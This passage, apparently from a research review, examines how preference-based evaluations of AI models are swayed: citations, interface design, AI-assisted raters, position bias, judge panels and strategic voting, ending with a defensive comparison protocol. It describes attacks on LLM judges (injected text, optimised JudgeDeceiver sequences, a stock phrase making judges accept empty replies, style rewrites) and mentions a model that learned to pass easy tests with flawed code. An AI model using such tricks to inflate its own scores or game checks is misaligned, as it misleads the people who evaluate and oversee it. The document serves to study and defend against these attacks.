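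The evidence on confident tone is older. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 research in which people approved of flawed answers that sounded assertive.

### Citations as a sign of quality

Citations can win votes even from readers who don't check them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web and added citation counts to the Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena's style control does with length. Answers with more citations won more often.

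Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. The coefficient for irrelevant citations (0.27) was almost as large as the one for supporting citations (0.29). With either coefficient, one unit of difference would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

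The votes came from ordinary use, so the citations may not have caused the preference. Models that cite more sources may also search more thoroughly and write better answers. A randomised experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would show whether the citations themselves sway voters.

Researchers seem harder to sway with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 preferences from 102 researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. After adjusting for length and content, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, PhD-level annotators also penalised answers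 whose citations didn't match the reference list.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, so their negative result mostly concerns repeatedly citing the same sources. Search Arena's citation count may have captured some of the benefit of variety. The raters also differed in expertise, and neither study shows how much that affected the results.

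### Changing how people choose

The rating page, like the answers, can steer raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes designing these pages as more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes to them affect users.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the page where participants gave their preferences. Participants watched a vehicle follow two short paths across a grid and said which path they preferred. RLHF software usually interprets such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires a strength for each path. That strength can be the points the vehicle scored on the path or the negative of the path's regret, which is how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible ones.

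Suppose the vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. It starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 44. On path A it picks up a coin in three moves but ends seven moves from the goal. On path B it goes three moves straight towards the goal. Path A scores higher, at −2 against −3. But the vehicle can still finish with 44 after path B, and with only 41 after path A. Path B is therefore better when judged by regret, which is 3 for path A and zero for path B.

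In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's points, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their choices shifted towards the paths favoured by the number they saw.

A developer training a chatbot can't display such numbers because they don't know the true scoring rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also taught people to judge by points or by regret, with ten people in each group, and both groups' choices shifted as intended. The training carried over to a different game for points but not for regret, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate and the participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant in some settings but not others.

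Wording can also affect how harmful people judge a prompt to be. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 1 to 100, and rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the average by 17.7 points. But the survey had 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

### Better measurement or steering

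Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules for a game, so the researchers could test whether this helped by training software on people's choices and seeing how well it played. Showing people points or regret usually led to software that played better. Teaching people to judge by points made their choices more consistent with the theory, but the software trained on those choices played comparatively poorly. Consistent choices are therefore not enough to show that a new interface measures preferences better.

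Chatbot comparisons rarely have scoring rules to check votes against. Suppose a site starts showing the number of sources beside each answer. The change has improved the measurement if votes then agree more often with careful fact-checks, but it has steered voters if they merely start to favour answers with more sources, even if the designer meant well.

Whether a change to the rating page is manipulation also depends on who makes it and when. Asking raters to look for factual errors first will help accurate models, which is reasonable if the ranking is supposed to measure accuracy. But a developer that tries ten versions of the instructions and keeps the one under which its own model wins is manipulating the ranking, even if every version sounds sensible. No rating page is neutral, because every page has to ask some question and show the answers in some form.

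### Whether time and AI help raters

More time should help a rater check a long answer, but none of these experiments varied the time limit alone. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers could find them. The programming raters spent only slightly more time on the trained model's programs and made many more mistakes, so a little extra time may not be enough.

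AI assistance can persuade raters as well as inform them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks with known answers, such as spotting deceptive replies and unsafe plans. One form of assistance listed up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons. The other used Gemini to split the task into parts and fill in those it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of majority votes among three raters.

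| Items | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's list | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, Gemini's parts | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Raters did better on the items the AI got right, but they corrected far fewer of its errors, where a second opinion would have been most useful. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the changes.

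In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and had no significant effect on their accuracy when the AI was wrong. People still adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions.

How an interface presents AI help affects how much raters rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters relied too much on an AI's verdict when they saw it with evidence and reasoning. Showing them two opposing verdicts side by side, as in a debate, seemed to reduce this overreliance.

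Assistance worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who had its help caught most of its mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. Checking one specific requirement at a time may have made the AI's errors easier to see than in a long, persuasive answer.

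An AI helper is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. In Shi, Christ and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's failures across items was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's and models' failures. A rater who adopts one model's opinion of another may therefore miss errors that an unassisted person would have caught.

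## Designing comparisons that are harder to steer

Many defences, such as injection detectors and login checks, each deal with one kind of attack. An evaluator can also design the comparison so that several kinds of manipulation have less effect.

### Showing the answers in both orders

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A model whose answers always come first then wins 70% of its comparisons without being any better. If the judge compares each pair again with the answers swapped, the model wins 70% in one order and 30% in the other, which averages to 50%.

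Averaging the two orders also makes real differences look slightly smaller. For example, an unbiased judge might prefer one model's answers 60% of the time. If coming first multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 2.33 (0.7/0.3) and coming second divides them by 2.33, that model wins 78% of comparisons when it comes first and 39% when it comes second, an average of 58.5%.

A stricter rule counts a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and records a tie otherwise. The share of verdicts that change when the order is reversed shows how much the judge depends on position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this share on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs with trusted verdicts. Reversal changed 32.0% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from four MiniMax models. More accurate judges generally changed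 fewer verdicts.

Swapping the order of the answers removes only the advantage of position. Answers containing the JudgeDeceiver attack, which its designers optimised for every position, usually won in both orders with Mistral-7B as the judge. Swapping also doesn't remove any advantage from padding or a confident tone, because these are part of the answer in either order.

### Using several judges

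If an attack fools each of three judges with probability *p*, and the judges fail independently, it fools a majority with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If an attack fools each of three judges 40% of the time, and the judges err independently, it fools a majority of them 35% of the time. If the attack transfers perfectly, so that it fools either all three judges or none, the panel fails 40% of the time, just like a single judge. A panel can also do worse than a single judge. An attack that fools each judge 60% of the time fools a majority of three independent judges 65% of the time.

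Real panels fall between independence and perfect transfer. Yang, Hou and Yang model this by making some items harder than others for every judge. The chance of an error varies between items according to a beta distribution with mean *p*, and a correlation ρ sets how much it varies. For three judges and an attack with *p* = 0.4, the model gives these figures.

| Correlation between judges' failures | Chance that the attack fools a majority |
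|---|---|
| 0 | 35.2% |
| 0.3 | 38.2% |
| 0.7 | 39.7% |
| 1 | 40.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the panel's benefit.

Yang, Hou and Yang measured much higher correlations on LLMBar. Errors across repeated samples from the same judge had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A single vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. These were ordinary errors, and failures under attack may be more or less correlated.

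Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of models under attack in 2025. Attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against a committee of seven different models, and between 15.3% and 26.8% of the time against a committee of five. Mixed committees resisted attacks better than committees of models with the same architecture.

The strongest attack on Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge, succeeded 73.8% of the time against that model alone and 19.3% of the time against the committee of seven. The Condorcet jury theorem says that a majority is more reliable than its members if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. It can't explain this improvement because Gemma was usually wrong under attack. A majority of seven independent judges as weak as Gemma would be wrong about 92% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* attributes the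 improvement to the committee's diversity. The other members probably resisted text that worked on Gemma.

A panel's value therefore depends on how well an attack transfers between models, and the evidence is mixed. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks carried over between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 21% to 32% of the time. But Al Masoud and colleagues report that JudgeDeceiver sequences optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 88% with Claude 3 Sonnet. A panel of those three models would offer little protection. An attacker who knows the panel could also tune the text against all its members at once.

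*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the research organisation RAND for testing LLM judges. In one experiment, judges read records of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the agent had broken a set of rules. The best panel of three judges was right 90.6% of the time, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. There were only 32 records, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from using a panel.

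Letting judges debate doesn't necessarily help either. When Yang, Hou and Yang paired Qwen3-4B with the stronger GLM-5.1, the pair's accuracy rose by 24 points during the debate but ended at 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone. Some of the rise may not have come from the debate, because the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and didn't record how often this happened.

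A panel can also deal with LLM judges' tendency to favour their own answers. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a "leave-one-out" rule, under which every model on the panel gives a verdict except the one being judged.

### Scoring answers separately or side by side

Pointwise scoring was easier to manipulate than pairwise comparison in several experiments, including those of Raina and colleagues and those in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Maloyan and Namiot recommend pairwise comparison for this reason.

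*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The study took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the answer that the judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on pointwise scores. The study had already combined the verdicts from both answer orders, so swapping the order did not prevent these reversals.

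They also used prompts with formatting rules that software could check. When both answers followed every rule, pointwise judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Pairwise judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the template allowed ties. When two answers are equally good, pairwise judges seem to pick a winner based on differences in style.

The two groups of studies tested different kinds of manipulation. Raina and colleagues inserted text to raise a grade, while Tripathi and colleagues changed the style of an answer. Style stands out more when the answer is shown beside a plainer one.

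*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* counts any rise in a pointwise score as a success, while Tripathi and colleagues count only a change in which answer scores higher. An attack that raises an answer's score from 5 to 6 when its rival has a 7 succeeds by the first measure and fails by the second. The choice of measure matters even for edits to style. BITE succeeded more often under pointwise scoring than in pairwise comparisons, but a one-point gain was enough to count as a pointwise success.

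*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRePair, a method that combines the two formats. The judge assesses each answer without seeing the other, then uses both assessments to give a pairwise verdict. The table shows how often each method agreed with human verdicts. The adversarial set contains 319 LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

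| Judge and test set | Pointwise | Pairwise | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, adversarial | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, adversarial | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, adversarial | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MT-Bench | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Pointwise scoring did better than pairwise comparison on the deceptive pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. It may have done worse on MT-Bench partly because it can give both responses the same grade, which leaves no winner.

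Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on the adversarial set. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it. Asking for both assessments in a single reply barely helped (GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.1% to 37.6%), so the benefit came from hiding the other answer.

PRePair helped weaker judges most and made almost no difference to GPT-4o. It needs an extra model call for each answer, though an evaluator can reuse an assessment in later comparisons. The tests didn't include instructions aimed at the judge, which could corrupt the separate assessment and, through it, the final verdict.

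### Checking answers against facts

For some prompts, an evaluator can replace the judge's preference with a factual check. Software can run a program, compare a mathematical result with a reference answer or count the paragraphs in a reply. Inserted praise has no effect on such checks, although it affects LLM judges even on tasks where a check is possible. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, attacks on code generation succeeded in 61.7% of pairwise comparisons, averaged over three attacks and four judges.

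The check has to be thorough, since the programming model in Wen and colleagues' study learned to pass two easy tests with flawed code. The check is also weaker if a language model does it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one stock phrase led Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to accept an empty reply 60% to 90% of the time, although both judges had the correct answer. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute this to judges solving the problem themselves instead of assessing the reply.

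When the main prompts have no answer key, an evaluator can mix in known-answer items to test the judge instead of the models. These items are comparisons or answers with a verdict established in advance. Dev and colleagues' software creates them by rewriting an acceptable answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric, or an unacceptable one so that it clearly meets the rubric, which should flip the correct verdict.

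The judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, they gave the right verdict on 63% of the flipped items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 50% of those from FORTRESS, which concerns national security and public safety. Each test had only about ten items, so a judge that scored 50% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

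The harness also changes an answer's layout, wording or length while keeping its meaning, and checks whether the score stays the same. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout affects judges more than paraphrasing does. On student essays, scores matched the expected grade 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% after paraphrasing. But they matched only 38% of the time when the judge graded the same essay again. Much of the apparent effect of layout on essays may therefore come from the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

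Another kind of known-answer item gives the judge two copies of the same answer, so any consistent preference is an error. A judge can pass this test without giving useful verdicts, for example by always declaring a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a 102-item study that passed every test with copied answers but failed both of its strict tests of whether the verdicts were useful.

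Known-answer items can expose a poisoned judge or a bad rubric, but not an attack that appears only in the target model's answers. To look for such an attack, an evaluator can add the same kind of factual error to real answers from both models and check whether the judge detects it equally often in each. If the judge misses more errors in one model's answers, something in those answers may be interfering with its judgment.

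For many requests, an evaluator can verify only part of the response. Software can count the toys in a list of suggestions, and a person can confirm that the toys exist, but neither can prove that one list is more imaginative than another. To judge that, the evaluator has to rely on preferences, ideally including blind ratings from people who have time to read the lists.

### What voting theory says about strategic votes

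People who vote on a leaderboard may misreport what they prefer. A voting rule is called strategyproof if misreporting never gets a voter a better result. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick one winner without using chance. It shows that if at least three options can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if a single voter always decides the result.

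A supporter of model A might vote strategically on a leaderboard when shown answers from B and C. If B is A's closest rival for first place, the supporter could vote for C despite preferring B's answer. That vote lowers B's score and may put A on top. Min and colleagues' attack on all battles exploited the same effect.

Some of the theorem's assumptions hold on Chatbot Arena. It has more than three models, any of them can come first, and the same votes always produce the same scores. But visitors vote on a few pairs of models instead of submitting rankings. The site chooses the pairs partly at random and hides the models' names until after the vote. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each user has a fixed ranking of the models and always votes according to it, but calls this a simplification. A real user may prefer one model for code and another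 for stories.

The theorem also counts each voter once, while an attacker on a public site can open many accounts. It therefore doesn't prove that Chatbot Arena can be manipulated, and the rigging simulations are better evidence of that. But the theorem suggests that a new scoring formula alone is unlikely to remove the reward for strategic voting.

With only two models, the theorem no longer applies, and simple majority voting is strategyproof, meaning that someone who wants model A to win can't do better than vote for it. But an employee of A's developer would vote for A every time, regardless of the answers. A strategyproof rule encourages people to report what they want, which may have little to do with quality.

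Even when everyone votes honestly, a ranking can ignore the preferences of a large group. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The top three models in the Bradley-Terry ranking are *a*, *b* and *c*, which the second group likes least. Their alternative is meant to include every large group's favourites near the top, but it needs many comparisons from each user and assumes that users answer honestly.

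*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers people who supply training preferences and might exaggerate them to pull a model towards their own taste. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, limits the gain from misreporting to at most a small amount ε.

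Using the median of people's stated preferences instead of the average can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it can also leave people less satisfied overall. Suppose three people want answers of 2, 3 and 9 paragraphs. The average is 4.7, but the third person can raise it to 9 by asking for 22. The median is 3 whether that person asks for 9 or 22, so exaggerating doesn't help. However, the median doesn't reflect how far the third person is from the others. If each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the length they want and the length chosen, the total is 37 at the median and 28.7 at the average.

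The loss in performance can be much larger in training. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best policy for the group, where *k* is the number of people supplying preferences. Its own method uses a median of their estimated preferences and is only approximately strategyproof. But its results approach the best policy as the numbers of people and examples grow, if the data cover enough of the possible answers.

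### A protocol for comparing two models

The following protocol compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts that neither developer has seen. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Fix the rules.** Before collecting any answers, the evaluator records the exact version and system prompt of each model, the judges, the template, the rubric and the treatment of ties. Each developer submits one version.

2. **Separate the checkable prompts.** Software scores the 300 prompts that have tests or reference answers. The evaluator reports this result separately, so that a large lead in style can't hide a loss in accuracy.

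3. **Choose three judges.** They come from different companies, and neither A's nor B's developer made any of them. The evaluator tests candidates on material similar to the prompts, because no judge in Yang, Hou and Yang's study was best on every dataset. Price is a poor guide. In Dev and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average scores on HarmBench and FORTRESS and cost much less to run than the other judges.

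4. **Judge the 700 open-ended prompts.** After screening the answers for injected instructions, each judge assesses them separately and then compares them in both orders. It awards a win only if both orders agree. The winner needs two of the three judges, and anything else is a tie. This takes 8,400 model calls (700 prompts × 3 judges × 4 calls).

5. **Hide 100 known-answer items among them.** Half contain two copies of the same answer. The other half contain an answer and a copy with an added error, drawn equally from A and B. If the judges miss many of the errors or prefer one copy to the other, the evaluator stops and investigates.

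6. **Ask people to check a sample.** Raters who don't know which model wrote which answer review 100 of the open-ended pairs, including some on which all three judges agreed. A bias that every judge shares won't show up as disagreement.

7. **Attack the comparison before publishing.** Someone outside the evaluation team tries to raise the losing model's score without improving its answers. This person may use practice prompts and all three judges, and tries both style edits and inserted text. The evaluator then applies the best attacks to the 700 real answers and repeats step 4. If the test leads to a change in the template or the panel, the evaluator starts again with new prompts.

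8. **Publish the records.** Yang, Hou and Yang's checklist includes the number of unreadable replies and how the software handled them, the effect of reversing the order and the correlation between judges' errors. The evaluator adds the known-answer and attack results, and keeps the raw replies.

Suppose A wins 330 of the open-ended comparisons, B wins 250 and 120 are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, A scores 55.7%. The 95% interval is about 52.4% to 59.1%, so chance is unlikely to explain A's lead.

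In the attack test, rewriting B's answers in a more confident style lowers A's score to 51.0%. Since style alone can remove most of A's lead, it might also have created that lead. To check, the evaluator has a language model rewrite both sets of original answers in the same plain style and repeats the comparison. If A still scores about 55%, its lead probably comes from content. If A falls to about 50%, the evaluator should report that the judges preferred A's style and that the comparison found no clear difference in content.
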